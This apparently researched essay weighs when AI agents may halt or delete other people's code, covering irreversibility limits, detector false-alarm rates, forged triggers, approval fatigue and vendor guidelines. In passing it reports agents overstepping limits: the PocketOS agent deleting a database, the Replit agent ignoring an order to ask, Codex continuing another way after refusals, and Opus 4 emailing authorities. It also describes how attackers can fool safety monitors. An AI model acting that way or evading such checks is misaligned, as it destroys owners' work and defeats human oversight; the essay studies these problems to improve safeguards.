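Comparing each repair with the largest one in the same incident creates another problem. A restart with a blast radius of 3 scores 0.55 and needs approval when the largest radius is 6. If the model also proposes a drastic repair with a radius of 10, the same restart scores 0.73 and goes ahead, though it is no safer. Because the model writes the list of proposals, it can change which of its repairs need approval, even by accident. A fixed limit avoids this. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running large computer networks, the operator sets a maximum blast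 radius, and the system blocks anything above it and refers it to a person.

### A separate bar for irreversible acts

A fixed limit on reach would still allow a small permanent deletion. A more direct remedy is to judge irreversible acts by a separate test instead of weighing their permanence against their reach. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for defending computer networks, the system may take only reversible steps by itself, such as isolating an email or cutting off a session, and must supply a script that undoes each one. A person must always explicitly authorise wiping data or destroying a credential.

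In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those nobody can undo. They suggest that an agent may carry out a restorable action and then notify someone, but may never carry out an irreversible one on its own initiative. They count an action as restorable only if somebody has recorded the previous state in full, the agent or user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

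Their experiments show why an undo command is not enough. In one, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged both sets of changes preserved that work, but when the two edits fell on the same line, the method had to leave the file as it was. So an action can become harder to reverse as other people build on it, and a fixed score like GuardedAct's 0.90 can't reflect that.

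A separate bar has its own difficulties. Sufi, with an AI's help, rated 148 of the tools that agents use, agreed with the project's draft rating for only 75, and usually chose a more cautious class for the rest. The bar can also produce many questions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded sessions, requiring a prompt before any action harder to undo than a restorable one. Only 119 of the 770 successful, attack-free sessions would have run without a prompt. They also recommend asking each time before an action that affects a service's availability. Read literally, that advice could forbid the emergency halts that urgency best justifies, so an operator who adopts such a bar should treat an interruption differently from a permanent loss.

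The main objection to a bar on permanent acts is that waiting can also cause permanent harm. Once an intruder has copied customers' medical records, no backup makes them secret again. Sophos reports that 79% of data theft happens outside business hours, so an agent that waits for permission may allow that harm. In most such cases, though, the agent can cut the intruder's connection, which somebody can restore later. The objection therefore supports a quick halt, which the bar allows.

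The question is harder when destruction is the only way to prevent the loss. Suppose a thief has a laptop full of unencrypted patient records, the laptop comes online for one minute, and an agent could wipe it. The agent has nothing to halt, and the person on call may need five minutes to respond. Under Ghanem's rule, the machine may not act outside the limits that people set in advance, even if the action can't wait. The records would be exposed unless somebody had foreseen the situation and authorized the wipe.

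That is a real drawback, but the company can avoid most of it by authorising this wipe beforehand for laptops that users have reported stolen and whose files it has backed up. If the agent then wipes the wrong laptop, the user loses a day but gets the files back. Without such a rule, the agent would have to decide within a minute whether the laptop was stolen and whether it held the only copy of anything someone needed. The agent at PocketOS made a similar guess when it assumed that a storage volume belonged only to the test system.

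## What speaks against letting an AI system act first?

Most of what an agent sees on a company's computers is harmless, so most of what even a good detector flags will be harmless too. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If an agent halts everything the detector flags, only about 9% of the actions it halts are harmful.

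The halting rule in the previous section started from an agent that was 90% sure. Here, a flag raises the probability of harm only to 9%, even though the detector sounds more reliable than that agent. With an engineer half an hour away, the earlier example required a probability of harm above one in six (about 17%), so the flag alone would not justify a halt.

### How often detectors are wrong

This problem tends to be easy to miss in published accuracy figures, because researchers usually test detectors on collections in which harm is common. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for agents an attacker has taken over or that behave abnormally. Such cases made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. At a more realistic attack rate of 2%, one of their own detectors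 would give about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only four alerts in 1,000 would be true. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, so its error rate also depends on how closely a company's normal work resembles an attack.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar result for detecting agents that fail at their tasks. Nearly all the detector's flags were right in a test where 87% of the runs had failed. If only 1% of runs failed, about 6% of the flags would be right.

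Better detectors raise fewer false alarms, but still too many. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene against rogue agents, 8.1% of the test cases were rogue. A detector that matched fixed patterns was wrong in 91% of its alerts, and a language model acting as judge was wrong in 40%. If only 1 case in 1,000 were rogue, about 98% of the same judge's alerts would be wrong.

Serious harm may be even rarer than that. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. These figures leave out any harm the monitor missed.

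False alarms have been a problem in code security for years. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) examined 433 alarms from a tool that scans code for bugs at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Of these, 328 were false, and each alarm took a person 10 to 20 minutes to check. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) found that most tools tested on real projects were wrong in more than three-quarters of their warnings. OpenAI's agent Codex did far better on C and C++ projects, where only two of its 22 warnings were false, but about a third of its warnings on Java projects were false. Codex also did most of the grading of warnings, including its own, and people who checked a sample agreed with about 94% of its grades.

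When a program acts on a false alarm, it can stop many people's work at once. In July 2025 npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared code, removed a harmless package called Stylus as malicious. Checkmarx (2025), a security company, reports that programmers who relied on the package could not build their software for about 12 hours.

### A second check and a cheaper halt

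The best reply is that nobody has to halt every action a detector flags, or make each halt expensive. Suppose that each harmful action would do $1,000 of damage, and that a slower second check, run only on flagged actions, correctly identifies 95% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones.

| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions halted, out of 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Harmless actions halted, out of 99,900 | 999 | 50 |
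| Share of halts that are right | 9% | 65% |
| Damage prevented | $99,000 | $94,000 |
| Cost of false halts at $200 each | $199,800 | $10,000 |
| Cost of false halts at $5 each | $4,995 | $250 |

With one check and a $200 false halt, the company loses twice as much as it saves. Either adding the second check or making halts cheaper would bring the savings above the losses. Neither change would make deletion worthwhile, because 50 wrongful deletions at $50,000 each, the figure from the earlier example, would cost $2.5 million.

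Actual second checks perform roughly as the table assumes. At Tencent, the best method combined a language model with conventional program analysis. With Claude Opus 4 as the model, it removed 94% of the false alarms and kept 88% of the real bugs. That would leave about 92 real alarms and 20 false ones, with 13 real bugs discarded.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement, in which a classifier, instead of the user, reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons longer about the actions the first flags, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would raise the share of blocks that were correct from about 1% to 17%. The miss rates come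 from only 52 real cases.

The chance of a false block grows with the number of actions checked in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of a block even if the agent never tries anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work. But false blocks alone could produce that figure if sessions were about that long.

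These false blocks do little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Stopping somebody else's running system can do far more. On May 19, 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, the hosting company from the PocketOS case. According to webhosting.today (2026), Google restored access within seven minutes of Railway's emergency request, but Railway needed about eight hours to get its services running again. An operator that wants to limit this harm therefore has to know how long each system takes to restart, and exempt the slow ones or treat them differently.

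### Missing context

Work that looks destructive is often planned. A team that moves its data to a new system may finish by emptying the old one, and a company may hire security researchers to attack its own network. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* notes that attackers and defenders use the same techniques, and acknowledges that the company's monitors sometimes flag legitimate work.

The fact a system lacks can be as simple as a team's coding conventions. When Li and colleagues ran CodeQL, a traditional code scanner, on a project called gpac, it gave 6,345 warnings. Of these, 4,827 concerned a missing safety check that the project's conventions made unnecessary, as a programmer on the project would have known.

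Some strange halts, however, have causes other than missing context. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on a security design for agents, tested 50 legitimate actions under the design's strictest setting, which blocked 18. Only four of those blocks occurred because the system had too little information about what the agent was doing. In the other 14, a classifier trained on one sort of text misclassified routine actions such as writing a file. When such actions went straight to a check that considers context, none of the 50 were blocked.

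People lack context too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors wrongly flagged 17 of 49 harmless records and caught 30 of 55 sabotaged ones. At these error rates, if 1% of records were sabotaged, only 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be right. A person who reviews a machine's flag may also repeat its mistake. npm once deleted a legitimate programmer's account because its system flagged the account as spam and the employee reviewing the flag agreed.

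This is a good reply to people who want any human to make the decision, but a weaker one to people who want the agent to ask the owner of the work. The retailer's colleague knows why her job is blanking names, while a stranger on call may know less than the agent, which can at least search the company's email in seconds.

Companies can also supply context in advance. OpenAI lets security researchers apply for approved access, and a retailer could keep a list of planned migrations for its agent to check. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode in tests, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not say how the change affected false blocks.

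The objection that an AI system may lack context is strongest against permanent deletion, because the system can't restore the code if it learns the missing fact afterward. It also applies to stopping work that can't be resumed, or work whose deadline will pass before anyone can explain it.

### One misjudgment, many users

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to guard their systems, and a supplier sends them all a harmless but unusual update. If each copy of the model had an independent 1% chance of misjudging the update, about ten companies would have a false halt. If all the copies make the same judgment, there is a 99% chance that none halts and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still ten, but a supplier and its customers can cope with ten halts much more easily than with 1,000 at once.

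Real copies fall between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far copies of a model make the same errors when they answer forecasting questions. The correlation was about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

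With ten copies and r = 0.68, the result is 1.4, so ten copies that agree are only slightly better evidence than one. This also weakens the second check in the table above. If the second check is a copy of the first and repeats all its errors, the share of correct halts stays at 9%.

Having another company's model check the decision to halt is only a limited safeguard, because models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both studies used test questions and models that are now old, so they don't measure how often two models would make the same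 mistake about halting a user's code.

The simplest protection is to cap the number of halts, as Google does when it limits how many datacentre machines may go out of service per hour. With a cap of 20 halts an hour across all 1,000 companies, the shared mistake would stop 20 of them before a person had to review the halts. Independent errors, which average ten, would seldom reach the cap.

Someone has to count cases across customers, though, and usually only the provider can. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This helps one user whose classifier is making mistakes, but it would not reveal that thousands of others have the same problem. If no user is present, reaching either limit causes Claude Code to end the process.

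The Railway suspension shows that one decision can affect many users. Google's action affected many accounts, according to Railway's report as quoted by InfoQ (2026). TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* reports that Railway alone has more than three million users, who run about 10 million services and databases on it. Google has not said whether an AI model was involved. A fixed rule can fail in the same way because it also treats every matching account alike.

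A cap on automatic halts can leave companies unprotected when the danger is real. If an attack hits all 1,000 companies in the same hour, a cap of 20 leaves 980 without an automatic halt, so the system should alert people who can quickly raise the cap when it is reached. A cap is not enough for permanent deletion, because 20 companies could still lose their data for good.

### Forged triggers

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. This keeps out people who guess, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock that user out. An AI agent that can halt or delete code has the same weakness on a larger scale, because someone who can imitate the signs of danger can make the agent act against its owner.

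An attacker can misuse an AI agent without breaking into it, by influencing what it reads. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, calls this an attack on delegation. An agent that defends a network, if attacked this way, might block a legitimate service, withdraw the wrong person's credentials, or take a step that hides the intruder's location. The agent's permissions would allow all of these actions, although its owner would never have wanted them. Dykstra argues from examples and reports no experiments, so the paper shows that such attacks are possible but not how common they are.

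Some experimental evidence suggests that outsiders can influence what detectors flag. When Abbasi and colleagues altered one feature of the text that an attacker controls, the share of attacks their detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. That test made real attacks look harmless. Making harmless work look like an attack may be easier, since detectors already flag so much harmless work without outside interference.

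A false halt can also help an attacker who did not cause it. Checkmarx points out that the Stylus outage gave criminals a chance to offer frustrated programmers fake workarounds.

The best defence is to base the decision on evidence that an outsider cannot write. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker could plant instructions. It also doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic accepts that this protection leaves the classifier with even less context. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

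No filter will stop every forgery, so the damage a successful one can do matters. If a forgery tricks the agent into halting code, the owner loses some hours. Websites accept a similar risk when they lock accounts, because the lock is temporary and prevents something worse. A forgery that triggers a permanent deletion does all the damage the attacker intended. Attackers could also use decoys to exhaust a cap on halts before the real attack, which is another reason to have a person check when the agent reaches the cap.

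### A provider's own interests

A provider may gain from stopping a customer's work. For example, Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 in June covered research that its competitors do. This conflict of interest is a concern even if each halt looks reasonable, and it is separate from whether anyone should have such power over other people's work.

A provider usually has a commercial reason not to suspend customers, because it earns money when they use its service. The Stack reports that Railway says it spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud. But Google also sells hosting, so the two companies partly compete. Nothing suggests that this rivalry played a part in the suspension, but Google has given no public explanation, and Railway's customers have no way to check whether it did.

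Published rules are part of the answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells customers that it may temporarily withdraw access to certain models if suspicious activity passes set thresholds, and that this can affect a whole organisation if the customer has not given each user a separate identifier. The customer's program receives a specific error code, and the customer can contact support to regain access before a seven-day period ends. This is much better than withdrawing access without explanation, but the page does not give the thresholds, and the appeal goes to the company that made the decision. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the thresholds private, since attackers who knew them would stay just below them. An outsider would therefore have to check whether OpenAI applies them equally to its competitors.

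Social media offers the largest test of such review. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested directly with them. Companies therefore often don't stand by their first decision when a user contests it, though 30% is not the error rate for all decisions, because people mostly contest those they think are wrong.

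Users can also go to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reviews removed posts and suspended accounts on six platforms, including Facebook and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). According to RTÉ, it received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and decided more than 10,000. But it says that in most disputes about suspended accounts, the platforms do not supply the content it needs to make its own judgment. A reviewer of AI halts could not judge a case without the provider's logs either, and even with them might take weeks to decide about a job that mattered only for a day. It would mainly be useful for finding patterns, such as halts that affect the provider's competitors unusually often.

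A conflict of interest is almost as strong a reason against halting code as against deleting it, which is not true of missing context. A week's suspension just before a product launch could badly damage a customer that competes with the provider, even if no files are deleted. Deletion may also destroy the evidence a reviewer would need to decide whether the customer broke the rules.

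## Does asking a person for approval work?

A company could avoid many false halts and wrongful deletions by making the agent ask first, normally through an approval prompt that lets a person accept or refuse an action before the agent takes it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. The agent at Replit ignored an order to ask, so the prompt has to come from software that the agent can't skip. Even then, the prompt gives no protection if people accept every request.

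### What developers report

Wu and colleagues recruited developers in August and September 2026 and discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicated, hasty or otherwise suspect. They asked how often respondents approved each of seven kinds of action without looking closely, and 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

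Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful when approving actions. Among those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that people can study finished code but have to predict what a command will do. However, developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of a file's old and new versions, also looked more closely at destructive commands before approving them.

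Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, though a survey can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first. Wu and colleagues also point out that quickly approving a familiar, harmless action is sensible. But only 41 of the 203 developers (20%) logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no regular way to discover a mistaken approval later.

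*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to approve an agent's request if it only involved reading. More than 80% were more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment or if its access had clear limits, and 57% were more willing if they trusted the tool or its maker. Asked what they would never allow, 61.7% named access to sensitive data, 58.9% named email or other personal information, and 56.1% named root access, which gives complete control of a machine. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion,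 although 69.2% were less likely to approve it. This ranking makes sense if a backup exists, because an engineer can restore a deleted file but can't take back a leaked password. But the person approving the deletion has to know whether there is a backup.

Even refusing a request may not prevent what was refused. One interviewee turned down several approval requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals.

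Wu and colleagues also propose four hypotheses, which their survey did not test:

- A preview of an action's effects leads to closer review and better decisions.
- Developers who watch an agent and interrupt it read its requests less closely.
- Developers read requests less closely as the number in a session grows.
- Demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand, and not the other way round.

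### What users accept and what they switch off

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some time switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About 5% of users have a rule that lets the agent run any command, and another 43% have rules that let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files.

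A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of all actions. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read the plans, though they may reject one because they prefer a different design rather than because it is dangerous.

Some experienced users may have switched from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of agent autonomy, in which new users let the agent do everything without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching can catch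 an agent that spends twenty minutes on the wrong design, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to requests as they see more of them. To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester refused it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

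Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. The decline still fits the third hypothesis of Wu and colleagues. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They were working on somebody else's test project and would lose nothing if it was damaged. An engineer would probably take more care with her employer's customer records.

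The size of the difference is uncertain. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of the sessions where a classifier approved them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users generally chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, but these people were working on their own projects.

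### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or over evidence against it. It can affect even an alert person answering the first question of the day. In a randomised trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms worked. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that each analyst had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, and that each choice had two reasonable answers. The researchers randomly told the agent which answer to favour, without telling the analysts.

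The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. Even analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited them to the agent.

The trial shows how hard it is for an approver to give an independent opinion. It doesn't measure how often people accept a bad suggestion, because both answers were reasonable and following the agent was not a mistake. At the retailer, the engineer on call would probably first hear of the problem from the agent, in words such as "a faulty job is destroying customer names", which present the fault as already established. If the agent said "a job is blanking names, and I don't know why", the engineer could decide whether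 the job was faulty without being given an answer first.

### A classifier in the person's place

Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had let through, so using both checks would have caught 943 commands.

The classifier did less well in the earlier test described in the previous section, missing 17% of dangerous actions from real sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside a company. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says that switching to the classifier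 is arguably a step backwards for users who check every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Few people seem to review that carefully, and in August Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes auto mode as the starting setting for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* reports that the company also advises against requiring manual approval for every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, since the agents it sells are more useful when they run for hours uninterrupted. It also designed the experiment that favours its product, though the human failure rate is so high that even a much lower one would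 still be poor.

A company might let a classifier handle routine actions and pass doubtful ones to a person. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

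| Who decided? | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed some actions to the participant | 10 | 53.9% |
| Rules the participant had set beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the group that decided everything, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so every failure was a human one. The participants approved 46% of these actions. Another group set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for deletion and three other kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did. Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-setting group alone, so the comparison was not fully random. But 12 of the 34 people in the group that decided everything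 also approved the permanent deletion.

### Before, during or after

A company can ask for consent before an action, announce the action and allow time for objections, or let the agent act and have someone review it later. These arrangements differ most in what happens if the person does nothing. Under the first, the action doesn't happen. Under the second, it goes ahead when the time for objections ends, and under the third, it has already happened.

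| Arrangement | What the person has to do | If nobody responds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | Be available, and judge an effect that has not happened yet | Nothing happens | People accept out of habit, or damage grows while the agent waits |
| Veto during a waiting period | See the notice in time, and object | The action goes ahead | The notice goes unread, or the owner is away |
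| Review afterwards | Read the record, spot the mistake and repair it | The action stands | Nobody looks, or no copy is left to restore |

A veto takes less effort than approval because people need to respond only when they disagree. Suppose the retailer's agent has halted the colleague's job and announces that it will delete the code in three days unless she objects. If she is on holiday and doesn't see the notice, the agent will still treat her silence as consent. Even people at work may miss a notice, as Knight Capital's staff did with the warning emails.

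Soft deletion gives a better warning than an email, because the owner may notice that something is missing. Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers time to notice, since a service usually breaks when its database disappears. Soft deletion works less well for backups, which owners don't miss until they need them. A waiting period is also useless for an emergency halt.

Review afterwards suits halts and reversals, which people can usually undo. Operators can also use it to learn how often their agent is wrong, which they can't learn from a single approval prompt. But someone must have time to do the review. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 software engineers and watched them code with an AI assistant. None put security requirements in their first instruction, though some had just described the relevant danger. They left security to the later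 review, where it competed with deadlines. An engineer with three hours to deliver some code told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything". Reviewers also can't recover permanently deleted work, although they can find out who was responsible.

Approval is therefore most useful for permanent acts, where nothing should happen if nobody answers.

### When approval is a real check

It helps to ask for approval only rarely, though that is probably not enough by itself. Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18, perhaps because neither number is large enough to tire anyone. The drop in Anthropic's experiment appeared after 50 prompts. A company that prompts staff only for permanent losses and a few other serious acts would stay well below that number, and its staff would have some reason to think each prompt mattered.

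People asked to approve a command also need to see what it will change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, found that most approval prompts in actual products show only a bare command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed them a command but not its effect on their files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains.

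*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested how much a preview could help, using pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command. The command ran a dangerous tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. Approvers that judged by the text blocked both alike. The paper's own system, CAPER, runs a command first and decides by its observed effects. It blocked only 1% of the harmless versions while safely completing the most dangerous tasks. CAPER decides automatically, so the experiment doesn't show that people would use a preview well, and the first hypothesis of Wu and colleagues remains open. But a person couldn't tell two identical prompts apart, however carefully they read them. A trial run also has limits, because an agent can test a deletion on a copy of the files but can't take back an email after sending it.

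At the retailer, a useful prompt might read: "Permanently delete the name-cleaning program. Last changed yesterday at 18:40. No other copy found." To answer it, the engineer may have to open the file or call someone. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action when they decided everything themselves. That is long enough to decide whether to buy a $12 insurance policy, one of the purchases in the test, but not to check for another copy of a program. If a developer receives 100 prompts a day, spending a minute on each would take more than an hour and a half, so managers who want real review have to allow time for it or cut the number of prompts.

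Mostly indirect evidence suggests that approvers need to know the work. Anthropic's testers did badly on a project that was not theirs. But Yan's participants knew exactly what they had asked for, read plain descriptions of the actions, and still approved many they had not requested. Knowing the work is not enough if people assume that the agent has a good reason. An operator can test whether its own staff make that assumption by occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking request that does nothing, as Anthropic did, and counting the refusals.

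Still, the person asked may not have the facts needed to decide. The engineer on call can decide whether to leave the job stopped until morning, but the system should ask the colleague about deleting the code.

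## What are AI models told to do, and do they comply?

An approval prompt appears only for actions that someone has listed in advance. For any other action, the model has to recognise that it should ask, and work out whom to ask. Developers try to teach models to do this by training them to follow long published documents on how they should behave, and by writing shorter instructions for each product.

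### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its core is a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users give conflicting ones. OpenAI also expects an agent to fill in details a vague instruction leaves out, while carefully controlling side effects.

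In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can take a lot of time. It asks Claude to lose less time, for example by making its choices easy to reverse and continuing with other work in the meantime. It also asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for confirmation is most worth the delay. This resembles the separate bar for irreversible acts described earlier, except that the model has to judge for itself which acts qualify.

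The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes an assistant that pursues the wrong goal from one that understands its task but carries it out badly. In OpenAI's example of a wrong goal, a user asks for a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes every file on it. To avoid this, the assistant should identify which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask the user where appropriate. To limit the damage from bad execution, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. OpenAI also wants agents to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and to agree with the user in advance on a scope that specifies which side effects are acceptable.

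If the work seems harmful, Anthropic and OpenAI both let their models object or refuse, but neither wants them to interfere. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude raise a concern, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline. Claude should not do something other than what the user asked for, and if it declines, it should not deliver a deliberately weakened result while pretending otherwise. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. A model that finds apparent wrongdoing during a task should generally take no unilateral action, and if people are in imminent danger, it may offer safety advice but do nothing more.

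Anthropic comes closest to allowing a model to act against its user on its own initiative. It accepts in principle that Claude might report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission after exhausting other options. But it tells Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for such reports. Opus 4's email to two government offices in the 2025 drug-company test would breach this rule. Even if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen the model, Anthropic wants it to stop helping and become passive, not to sabotage the thief's work.

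The ban on secretly weakened work is in tension with the hidden limits that Anthropic placed on Fable 5 in June. The two may be technically consistent, because the constitution covers what Claude decides to do and Anthropic imposed the limits from outside, but a customer who received a weakened answer would hardly care about the difference.

The sleeping colleague at the retailer is not a user in either company's sense, because both companies use the word for the person who instructs the model. The rules on side effects and scope protect her, as does Anthropic's view that Claude should avoid causing harm itself but has much less licence to prevent harm that nobody has asked it to address. On a natural reading of both documents, the agent should warn her and the engineer on call, and leave the job alone unless the retailer has authorised it to halt such jobs. If the damage is happening fast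 and nobody answers, OpenAI's wording favours letting the job run, while Anthropic's leaves more to Claude's judgement.

### The instructions in a coding agent

A system prompt is the text that a product gives the model before the user's first message. Programmers have extracted the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Code and posted copies online. In copies from early 2026, Anthropic tells the model to consider how reversible an action is and how widely its effects could spread. The model may freely edit local files and run tests, but it should ask the user before deleting files, dropping database tables, killing processes or overwriting changes not yet saved to version control. It should also ask before a forced push, which replaces a project's shared history with the agent's version.

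Anthropic tells the model that one approval does not cover other contexts. If a user lets the agent upload code once, the agent should ask again next time, unless the user has authorised such uploads in the project's standing instructions. The model is also told not to use a destructive action as a shortcut past an obstacle, and to investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, since they may be somebody's unfinished work. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent did almost exactly what the rule about obstacles forbids, though it ran in Cursor, which has its own prompt.

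These instructions are more concrete than the constitution, but the model still has to interpret them. A coding agent routinely starts and stops its own test programs, and users would lose patience if it asked about each one. It therefore has to tell its own processes from other people's, and if it mixes up two process numbers, it may mistake someone else's process for its own and see no need to ask.

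### Why an instruction is not a barrier

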